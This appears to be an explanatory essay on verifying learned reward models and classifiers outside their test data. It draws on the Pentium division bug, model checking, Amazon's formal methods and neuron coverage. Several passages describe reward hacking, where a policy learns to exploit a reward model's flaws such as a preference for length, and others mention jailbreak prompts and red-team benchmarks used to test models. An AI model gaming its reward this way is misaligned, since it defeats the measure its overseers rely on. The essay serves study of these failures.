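# Verifying learned reward models and classifiers on inputs outside the test data

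## What a test set shows and what it means to verify a learned model

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers judge such a model mainly by a test set, which consists of inputs that they kept out of training and for which they know the right output. Verifying the model means establishing something about its outputs on inputs outside that set, either by proof or by a measurement with stated assumptions. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, need this verification, but reward models, which score the work of another AI system during its training, need it more. Training pushes that system toward whatever scores well, which can lead it to produce inputs for the reward model that are unlike anything in the test set.

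### Classifiers and reward models

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a neural network converts a list of numbers into one score per class and the label is the class with the highest score. Engineers turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). For example, almost anyone can label photographs of pedestrians, but nobody can write down the rule by which pixels make up a pedestrian.

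A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or responses in place of human judgement during the training of another system. For language models, it takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number r(x, y). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is usually a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with an extra output that produces this number at the end of the response.

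The training data usually consist of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that a person prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) states this loss. A pair adds about 0.05 to the sum if the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 3, and about 3.05 if the model ranks it the wrong way round by the same margin.

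The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The labels are also less reliable than labels for photographs. Reasonable annotators disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an annotator may reward a confident but wrong answer.

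Once engineers have fitted the reward model, they use it to train a policy, which is the system that chooses responses. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-reward responses. Over many rounds, this becomes a search for inputs that the reward model scores highly. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is dangerous. Human comparisons are expensive, so training sets tend to be small, and if longer responses happened to win more often in the data, the reward model may have learned to score length. Training will then push the policy towards longer responses. This is an example of reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in quality.

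Some tasks do not need a learned reward model, because a rule-based checker can compare the final answer with a known correct one. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that this requirement limits rule-based checkers to mathematics and code that are easy to check. Learned reward models are used where no answer key exists.

### What a clean test supports

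Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently and see no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, for n above 30, as a reminder that a run of operations without a complication does not show that the risk is zero.

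*R-BED* (2026) reports that 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 bound it below 1%, and 2,995 bound it below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in this bound requires about ten times as many trials.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of achieving this result, while a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance. The result is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but close to no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

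The 0.1% bound assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often generate families of similar prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the rest. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, each prompt is worth about 0.29 of an independent one. The 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to over 0.3%. Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation, but correlation within families certainly loosens the bound.

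### Two kinds of unseen input

The bound also holds only for the test distribution, the probability distribution from which the testers drew their inputs. An unseen input, meaning any input absent from the test set, may or may not come from this distribution.

Unsampled inputs are ones the test distribution could easily have produced but didn't. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate across fresh draws from that distribution, but it doesn't identify which inputs fail. Off-distribution inputs have little or no probability under the test distribution, so a clean test gives almost no information about them. Kaur argues that if all the failures lie in a region with a tiny probability under the test distribution and a probability near one under the distribution met in use, the test comes back clean and the model fails nearly every time in use.

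Suppose a reward model gives absurdly high scores to a set of responses that make up one in a million of the test distribution. A test set of 3,000 random responses has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. But once a policy in training happens to produce one, the high score reinforces it, and such responses may soon be most of what the policy produces.

Applying a result from one distribution to another therefore requires an assumption that links them, such as an upper bound on the density ratio (how many times more likely an input is under the new distribution than under the test distribution). Such assumptions need justification. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the comparison used ordinary traffic, it doesn't show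 how similar the benchmarks are to real attacks.

Engineers can set off-distribution inputs aside for many classifiers, but not for reward models, which receive such inputs in normal operation because each round of training changes the policy and therefore its responses. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common view that a network should receive only inputs from its "data manifold", the small part of the input space that occurs in normal operation, and that there is no reason to require any particular output elsewhere. They add that this manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, which is a second problem with applying the view to reward models.

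### Coverage, model checking and neural network verification

A coverage metric measures how much of a system's structure a set of tests has exercised. In an ordinary program, the structure may be the lines of code or both outcomes of every branch. In a neural network, it may be the units, the small computing elements that make up each layer, and a unit is covered once some test activates it. Low coverage shows a tester where to look next, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the network works correctly, because a failure can depend on a particular combination of active and inactive units. A network of N units has up to 2^N such combinations (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*). For 100 units that is about 10^30, while a handful of tests may activate every unit at least once.

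Model checking starts from a description of a system as a set of states and rules for moving between them (the "model" here is that description, not a learned model). A program computes every state the system can reach and checks whether a property holds in each. If a state violates the property, the program prints the steps that lead there. At a pedestrian crossing, the property might be that cars and walkers never both have a green light, and the check includes states that only a very unlikely sequence of button presses would reach. The result doesn't depend on any probability distribution over inputs. However, each added component multiplies the number of states, and an error in the description can make the conclusion wrong.

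Neural network verification proves that an output condition holds for every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. It is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics or exhaustive computation to show that a statement holds for all the inputs it covers. A query has a precondition P, which defines the set of inputs, and a postcondition Q, which states what must be true of the output. For a network f, the claim to prove is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, give the example of a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. The precondition covers all inputs within a small distance of one recorded "fast" case, and the postcondition is that the label is not "slow".

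Verifiers look for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and violates Q. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that one exists. UNSAT, the desired result, means that none exists anywhere in the stated set. The field's annual competition follows this convention, and its rules award 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deduct 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

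The heavy penalty protects soundness, which means that a verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier always reaches a decision if given enough time, as the developers of the tool PyRAT use the term in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Many tools achieve soundness by computing, layer by layer, a range that each value in the network cannot leave. These ranges are wider than the true ones, so if every output in the computed range satisfies Q, every real output does too. Otherwise, the tool may have to return "don't know", which makes the method incomplete, as *FAME* (2026) explains. Splitting the input region into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation can settle many such cases.

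Ordinary testing is complete, meaning that it never rejects a true property, but unsound, because it can certify a false one. Szász and colleagues observe this of a search for counterexamples that certifies the network whenever it finds none. They also prove that a verifier can be sound for the idealised network and still be wrong about the deployed one, where rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations.

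The other practical limit is network size. The benchmark networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The sentence classifier among them has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. The reward models that Wu and colleagues tested have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### The missing specification

Reward models pose a particular difficulty that larger computers would not remove. A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs the system must give on which inputs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identified this dependence and noted that good specifications are hard to write even where formal verification has succeeded. Arithmetic provides the specification for a circuit that divides numbers, but in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem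 for learned models, in which people turned to learning because they could not write down a definition of correct behaviour, yet need that definition to verify the model. They judge that writing a specification over raw inputs would be no easier than programming the solution directly.

Researchers on classifiers mostly verify a substitute property, which is that every input in a small neighbourhood of a labelled input gets that same label. The proofs are valid, but they cover only inputs close to existing data, and *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) states that they give no real guarantee for unseen data. The substitute is even weaker for reward models, because a comparison records somebody's judgement rather than a correct score, and Bradley–Terry training does not fix an absolute reward level that could be required throughout a neighbourhood.

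People can still write partial specifications, which are conditions that an acceptable reward model should meet. The easiest is a bound on the score, which a designer can guarantee without a verifier by passing the final number through a sigmoid. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the maximum reward during training reduced reward hacking. However, a bound does not determine which responses deserve the highest scores.

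Another condition is that the score should not change when the instruction is paraphrased, but current models often violate it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to score recorded robot movements from 1 to 5 against an instruction, then reworded the instruction. The same recording could receive a 1 and a 5 when the wording changed between "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the goal, some general-purpose models gave more than half of the recordings both a failing and a passing score. A dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters did so for 11%.

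This condition is hard to state as a theorem because "paraphrase" has no formal definition. Jeung and colleagues had three language models check each rewording, and in a sample of 210, the models caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged as changing the meaning. That is respectable for a benchmark, but a theorem with this check as a precondition would depend on a learned judgement. Requiring equal scores may also be too strict when the prompt changes, because Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt.

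Wu and colleagues mainly set a weaker requirement, that the rewording not change which of two responses the model ranks higher, but models often fail it. In one benchmark's math problems, the right answer always appeared in a typeset box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

A third condition requires a refusal to score higher than an answer that complies, for every request in a stated dangerous set. This condition uses only score differences, which suits the way reward models learn. Wu and colleagues test a version of it by adding jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to stop a model from refusing. Conditions like this compare two outputs of the same network. VNN-LIB, the language in which verifiers receive their queries, could not express such comparisons before version 2.0, which the competition introduced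 in 2026.

A function that gives 1 to every refusal of a dangerous request and 0 to everything else, regardless of wording, would meet all three conditions, even though it would give a correct proof and a page of gibberish the same score.

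## The Pentium division table: states that testing never reached

Division is fully specified, but Intel still released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a divider that gave a wrong answer for about one in 9 billion pairs of numbers. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, noticed that his Pentium computed 1/824,633,702,441 incorrectly. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million. The error occurred because a few cells in a lookup table were wrongly left empty, in a region that random divisions almost never reach.

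### Dividing with a lookup table

The Pentium divides much as a person does long division, producing one digit of the quotient at a time, but it works in base 4 and uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With negative digits, each choice of digit can be less exact, because a later digit can make up for one that was slightly too large. For example, 29 is 2 tens plus 9 units, but it is also 3 tens minus 1 unit. Engineers call the method SRT division, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the 1950s.

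Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, sets out the rule. Let d be the divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and let p_k be the remainder at step k. The chip picks a digit q_k and computes

p_(k+1) = 4 (p_k − q_k d)

The digit has to keep the new remainder between −8d/3 and 8d/3. When p_k is between 4d/3 and 5d/3, either 1 or 2 works. When p_k is between 5d/3 and 8d/3, only 2 works.

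The chip looks up each quotient digit in a table of 2^11 = 2,048 cells, using seven leading bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. Many cells correspond to remainders outside the permitted range, and Intel filled those with 0. Five cells at the upper edge of the permitted range should have held 2 but also held 0.

The method cannot recover from an error this large. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, works through a limiting case where the divisor d is 1.125 and the remainder is 3, which equals 8d/3. The correct digit, 2, leaves 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 3 again. The faulty digit, 0, leaves 3, which becomes 12 when multiplied by 4. The register holds only values from −8 up to 8, so the chip stores 12 as −4 and calculates every later digit from a wrong remainder.

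The size of the final error depends on how early this happens. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return 4,195,835. A faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579, as Gwennap reported in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* in December 1994.

### Five missing entries or sixteen

Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), explains that engineers generated the table and then wrote a script to load it into the chip's circuitry, and that an error in the script left out a few entries. The number of missing entries is usually given as five.

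Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips, later examined the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the whole table from the pattern of transistors. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) concludes that a mathematical mistake left 16 entries out of the table, and that 11 of those omissions were harmless.

His explanation depends on how the chip stores the remainder. Carrying digits during addition is slow, so the chip keeps the remainder as two numbers and adds only their leading bits to look up a cell. Ignoring the other bits can make the sum slightly too small, and the chip then reads the cell one row below the right one. Each row covers a range of 1/8, so the designers had to lower some of the boundaries between regions of the table by 1/8 to allow for this error, but they had to leave the topmost boundary alone. In the faulty chip, the top edge of the "2" region follows the lowered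 line as closely as possible, which cuts off exactly the 16 cells.

A copying error would be unlikely to affect cells that fall so neatly along a line. In 1995, Pratt suspected that somebody had applied the lowering rule to the wrong boundary. Shirriff guesses that Intel's statement was technically true because the "script" was the program that generated the table and contained the mathematical mistake. No internal Intel record confirms this, but the layout of the cells is strong evidence.

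### The odds of finding the fault

Five of the table's 2,048 cells were bad, but they were hard to find by testing because divisions do not reach all cells equally often. Edelman proves that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10 of its binary expansion. The earliest an error can occur is the ninth step of the division. Gwennap gives the failure rate for random operands as 1.14 × 10^−10, or about one in 9 billion.

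The chance that a billion random divisions include at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1/9) ≈ 10.5%

If a billion divisions produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 failures in a billion, which is 27 times the true rate. It takes about 27 billion divisions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A finished 100 MHz Pentium could run that many in about three hours at its peak rate, but designers want to find errors before manufacture, when they have only a simulation. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues give the speeds for a later processor in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. The full simulation ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles a second and the finished chip at 2.66 billion. Before manufacture, a large server farm simulated a total of no more than a few minutes of the real chip's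 operation.

These figures assume random operands, but real operands are not random. Pratt took whole numbers from 1 to 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided pairs of them. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million, more than 20 million times the rate for random operands. For example, 4.999999/14.999999 is 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329. Numbers slightly below a whole number tend to have long runs of ones in binary, which the fault requires. In another experiment, Pratt started with only the number 1 and applied random arithmetic operations to the growing pool of results. Twelve errors appeared in 50 million divisions, or about one in 4 million.

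The choice of distribution also explains much of the public dispute over how serious the fault was. Intel assumed random operands and 1,000 divisions a day, and estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once every 27,000 years. IBM assumed operands more like Pratt's and 4.2 million divisions a day, and estimated one error every 24 days. Gwennap and Shirriff both find IBM's assumptions contrived, and Gwennap points out that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. Both companies were describing the same table, and neither could have learned from any number of random tests which operands customers would use.

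### Coverage and Pratt's argument

Random testing leaves it to chance which parts of a design the tests exercise. With a coverage criterion, testers list the parts and add tests until they have exercised every one. Software engineers commonly use three criteria, which differ in what goes on the list. For example, a program might contain the rule "if the door is open and the engine is on, sound the alarm".

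Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test, with the door open and the engine on, does this. Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the testers add a test with the door shut and the engine off. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Here that takes three tests: open and on, shut and on, open and off. The last two expose the mistaken "or". A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, compared with 2^n to test every combination.

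All of these criteria measure coverage only of what the programmer wrote. A case that the programmer forgot may have no statement, branch or condition to count. Kaivola and colleagues acknowledge this limit in describing coverage-driven testing at Intel, which they call very powerful in practice. Engineers list every interesting scenario they can think of and aim randomised tests at those, hoping to also hit most of the scenarios they did not think of.

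Pratt argues that the Pentium fault exposes a gap in this approach. Testers leave truly unreachable parts of a system off the list because no input can exercise them. Testers who believed that the five cells were unreachable would not have tried to construct tests for them, and could have reported full coverage after exercising every other cell, even though a division could still reach those five. The criterion assumes that the testers' belief about reachability is correct, so it cannot check that belief. Pratt adds that randomly generated tests have a better chance of finding the fault because nobody's beliefs steer them away from the supposedly unreachable part, although at one failure in 9 billion the chance is still small.

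Exercising all 2,048 cells would not have been enough either. The Pentium contained a circuit that stepped through the table's addresses and compared a checksum of the contents with a stored value. This was a good test for manufacturing defects, since a single wrong bit would almost certainly change the checksum. But Shirriff points out that it compared the table with the values Intel had intended, which were wrong.

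Intel's engineers repaired the table by putting 2 in every unused cell at the top, rather than filling in only the missing cells, so the repair didn't depend on anyone's belief about which of those cells a division could reach. The new table was also simpler to build, with 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

### Model checking step by step

Model checking settles which states a system can reach by computing them. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, trace the method to work that they published in the early 1980s, for which they received the Turing Award. The input is a finite set of states, a list of initial states, the transitions (which states can follow which), and a property to check. For a property of the form "nothing bad ever happens", the procedure runs as follows:

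1. Put the initial states in a set.
2. Check the property in every state that is new to the set. If one violates it, trace the path back to an initial state, print the path and stop.
3. Compute the successors of the new states, meaning every state that the system can enter from them in one step, and note which state led to each.
4. Add the successors to the set. If any of them are new, return to step 2. If none are, stop, because the set now contains every reachable state and the property holds in all of them.

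The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one. The printed path is the counterexample trace, which Clarke considers so useful for debugging that some people use model checkers for it alone.

For example, let x start at 0, and let each step add 4 and keep only the last digit (addition modulo 10). The set begins as {0} and gains 4, 8, 2 and 6 in successive rounds. The next step from 6 gives 0, which is already in the set, so the search stops with five states. This proves that x is never 5 in a run of any length. Watching the system for a million steps without seeing a 5 would not by itself prove this.

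If the system can reset x to 1 once, at any moment, the first round adds 1 as well as 4, and the second adds 5. The program prints the trace 0, 1, 5. The earlier proof was correct, but only for a system without the reset.

Some properties require something to happen eventually, such as "x will at some point be 6". A counterexample to such a property is an endless run in which it never happens, which in a finite system means a path into a loop. The original system satisfies the property because x reaches 6 on the fourth step. With the reset, x can go from 0 to 1 and then circle through 5, 9, 3, 7 and back to 1 forever.

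### State explosion

Each added component multiplies the number of states, so n independent components with m states each may have m^n combined states. Ten copies of the five-state counter have 5^10, or nearly 10 million. In 2009, Clarke and colleagues wrote that storing states one by one was practical for up to about a million states. The Pentium divider has far more states than that, because its remainder alone occupies a register of at least 68 bits.

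Symbolic model checking stores a formula in place of a list of states. For example, the condition "the last bit is 0" describes all 2^63 even values of a 64-bit number. The program computes successor states by manipulating the formula, which is often stored as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits. The saving depends on the set of states being regular enough for a short formula to describe.

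Abstraction discards detail that is irrelevant to the property being checked. For the original counter, it is enough to record whether x is even or odd. x starts even, and adding 4 and dropping the tens keeps it even, so it is never 5. Discarding detail can also cause false alarms. Parity alone cannot rule out x = 10, because 10 is even, although x never goes above 8.

A bounded search is good at finding bugs, but it explores only the first k steps and proves nothing about later ones. With the reset in place, a search limited to one step reports no problem, and a search of two steps finds the 5. Kaivola and colleagues say Intel used bounded model checking very successfully to find bugs in selected areas.

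An inductive invariant makes the search unnecessary. It is a condition that holds at the start and that every transition preserves, so it holds in every reachable state. The condition "x is not 5" is true of the original counter but is not inductive, because x = 1 satisfies it and the next value is 5. The stronger condition "x is even" is inductive, and it implies that x is not 5. Finding such a condition usually takes a person who understands the system.

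The invariant in SRT division is that the remainder stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3, where d is the divisor. It holds at the start. If it holds at one step and the table supplies a valid digit, subtracting q_k d leaves a remainder between −2d/3 and 2d/3, and multiplying by 4 gives one between −8d/3 and 8d/3. This argument covers every pair of operands and every step, so the proof needs only a finite check that each of the table's 2,048 cells holds a valid digit for every remainder and divisor within the bound that could select it.

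The faulty table fails this check at all 16 missing cells. Eleven of these failures are false alarms, because the way the rest of the table breaks ties keeps real divisions from reaching those cells. Edelman warns that a checker that does not know which cells are unreachable may reject a valid table. Accepting 11 false alarms would still have been worthwhile to catch a fault that cost $475 million.

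### Vacuous proofs

A model checker can also produce a worthless proof because the property is vacuously true. For example, "Whenever x is 7, an alarm sounds at the next step" is true of the original counter, which has no alarm, because x is never 7. Contradictory assumptions about the environment cause the same problem on a larger scale. No run satisfies all of them, so every claim about the runs that do is true, including "the divider is always right" and "the divider is always wrong".

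Engineers guard against this by having the tool find at least one run in which the condition occurs. They can also break the design deliberately and confirm that the proof then fails. Neural network verifiers have the same problem as model checkers: they return UNSAT for any property if the precondition describes an empty set of inputs.

### How Intel replaced tests with proofs

Researchers soon applied formal methods to SRT division. Edelman mentions a method by Randal Bryant that uses binary decision diagrams to check that a table keeps the remainder within its bounds, though he was unsure whether it would work directly on the Pentium chip. Indiana University's *The Pentium "Bug" Reading List* (2011) includes a 1999 paper in which Ruess, Shankar and Srivas verified SRT division with the theorem prover PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

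Intel made the verification of arithmetic circuits a priority after 1994 (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021). According to Kaivola and colleagues, a research effort verified the Pentium Pro's floating-point circuits once. On the Pentium 4, the product team did the work and repeated it as the design changed. For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main method of checking the whole execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out its more than 2,700 basic operations. Engineers still ran ordinary tests early in the design, but they dropped coverage-driven testing of this cluster entirely. The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time, a team comparable in size to one that relies on testing.

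The engineers' main technique was symbolic simulation, which feeds variables into the circuit instead of particular bits, so that each wire carries a formula in those variables. If the formula on the output wire is equivalent to the one in the specification, the circuit is correct for every input. An operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, too many to test individually. The engineers verified most operations in a single pass, but division was too complex, so they split its proof along the iterations of the algorithm.

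Each proof showed that the result equals the specification if certain assumptions hold. Some assumptions concerned the inside of the cluster, and the engineers proved them separately with an inductive invariant of about 800 parts. Others concerned the rest of the processor, and the team still used testing to find out whether these held. It translated them automatically into checks that ran during tests of the full chip, and the checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive.

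Five bugs got past the proofs. Full-chip tests caught two of them before manufacture, leaving three in the first silicon, the lowest number for any cluster of the processor. In two of the five cases, the engineers had not finished the relevant proof in time. The other three came from wrong specifications. One specification wrongly defined an output as irrelevant, and another repeated a rule from an earlier design that Intel had meant to change. In the last case, the cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory unit exactly, but the protocol produced the wrong type of error signal. Kaivola and colleagues found no bug that got past the proofs because the method itself had failed.

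### Amazon's 35-step bug

Distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate and any of them may fail, present a similar problem in software. At their scale, rare events also happen often. Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013, and at that rate an event as unlikely as the Pentium error would occur about every two and a quarter hours.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers there adopted TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems, and its model checker, TLC. One of the first applications was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Rath had designed the mechanism that keeps the copies consistent when machines fail. He had tested it extensively with lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that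 it was correct. He then spent a couple of weeks writing a 939-line TLA+ description and ran the model checker on a cluster of ten machines.

It found a bug that could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other processing. The shortest trace that showed the bug had 35 steps, so a search limited to 34 steps would have missed it. Design reviews, code reviews, tests and informal proofs had all missed it. The failure of the informal proofs fits Pratt's warning that hand-checked proofs create false confidence. Newcombe and colleagues don't accept that such a sequence is too improbable to matter, because Amazon had often seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

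In another case, an engineer described an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds. It then found that the team's fix, which they had already reviewed, still allowed the same problem to occur by a different route.

Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that the company was combining several methods by 2025. Many engineers had found TLA+ hard to learn, so teams also use P, a language for describing a design as state machines that exchange messages. They used P to check the redesign that gave S3 strong consistency, meaning that a read always returns the latest write. Engineers also run distributed systems in a simulator that controls the timing and order of every message. They generate random database queries and compare the answers with those of a simpler version, and they deliberately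 cause failures. Amazon's retail site ran 733 of these failure experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. The company also uses full mathematical proof for critical security boundaries, such as the rules that decide who may access what. Another team used a theorem prover to show that its faster code for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, was correct.

### The system and its description

Amazon's engineers usually ask about TLA+ how anyone knows that the program implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues reply that they do not know. TLC checked a description of a few hundred lines, not the program that customers use, and it checked an instance of limited size, which the engineers judged large enough for high confidence.

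Since 2023, Amazon has narrowed this gap with a tool called PObserve, which checks whether the P description allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs. This can reveal a mismatch between program and description, but only in runs that have taken place, so the evidence about the program itself is again a sample of its possible runs.

The proof also depends on a description of the environment. Amazon's engineers write down the assumptions behind their designs, for example that a process keeps its data in memory until it restarts. If that is false in a real data centre, the proof no longer applies, just as it no longer applied when the counter gained a reset. The engineers must also check the right properties. TLC missed a bug in one lock manager because nobody had set it to check that the system would eventually make progress. Brooker and Desai describe another class of failure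 that the usual properties do not capture well. A brief overload makes clients retry their requests, the retries add to the load, and the service stays unusable after the original cause has gone.

Some systems are harder to describe faithfully than others. Sifakis told Communications of the ACM in an interview that engineers can extract a mathematical model from hardware relatively easily, but that doing so for software is considerably harder. He said nobody knew how to build a faithful model of software together with the hardware that runs it.

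## Neuron coverage: counting which parts of a network the tests activate

A trained neural network is a short program that uses a very large table of numbers, called weights. For each layer, the program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. It follows the same steps for every input, so one test usually executes every statement and takes every branch, giving 100% statement and branch coverage. But these figures don't measure anything about the weights, which hold everything the network has learned.

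In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured test coverage in 15 networks for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten random test inputs executed every line of code in all of them. The researchers proposed counting the units that tests activate instead of the lines of code they execute. The same ten inputs activated no more than 34% of the units in any network, and 1.5% or less in three large image classifiers.

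### Active units and their combinations

An input activates a unit if the unit's output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. The neuron coverage of a test set is then

coverage = (units whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all units)

The formula in the 2017 paper requires a unit's output to exceed t on every test, but the paper's text and experiments require this on at least one test.

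Tests can activate every unit in a network and still miss a fault. For example, a network with four units takes two numbers, a and b, and is meant to output |a + b|. Unit 1 outputs a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 outputs −a if a is negative and 0 otherwise. Units 3 and 4 do the same with b. The network adds the four outputs, so it actually computes |a| + |b|. The test a = 1, b = 1 activates units 1 and 3, and the test a = −1, b = −1 activates units 2 and 4. The network gives the correct answer, 2, on both. With a threshold of 0, these two tests reach 100% coverage without finding the fault. But a = 1, b = −1 activates units 1 and 4, and the network gives 2 when the right answer is 0.

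Four units have 2^4 = 16 combinations of active and inactive, and the tests tried two of them. Seven of the others can never occur, because *a* cannot be both positive and negative. The remaining seven can occur, and the network is wrong in two of those. Testers can work out which combinations are reachable in a network this small, but in a large one they face the problem that made coverage fail on the Pentium, where the list of things to test depended on a belief about what could happen.

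The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues ran sets of 5,000 texts through Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Average coverage was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75.

### Finer criteria

Later criteria record more about each unit. For range coverage, testers run the training data through the network and note each unit's lowest and highest output. They divide that range into, say, 100 sections and count how many the tests reach, which distinguishes weak activation from strong activation. Boundary coverage uses the same ranges but counts outputs that fall outside them. Such outputs put the network in states that the training data never produced, so this criterion is the most relevant to off-distribution inputs.

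Other criteria involve several units together. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCover, a method that adapts the idea behind MC/DC to units in consecutive layers. In its sign-sign version, two tests cover a pair of units if the first unit's output changes sign between the tests, no other unit in its layer changes sign, and the second unit, in the next layer, also changes sign. This shows that the first unit can switch the second by itself. The method requires a great deal of computation because it compares every pair of tests and, for each, every pair of units. By Ren and colleagues' formula, 10,000 tests on 10,000 units would take about 10^16 steps.

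Combination coverage requires tests for every on-off setting of every group of t units in a layer. With t = 2, it would have caught the fault in the four-unit network, because some test would have had to activate units 1 and 4 together. However, a layer of 1,000 units has about 2 million such settings for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples. Even a test set that covered every triple could miss a fault that depends on four units.

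### Does raising coverage find more errors?

Pei and colleagues built a tool that uses coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually changes an input to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a previously inactive unit. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the input to detect an error. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guard rail.

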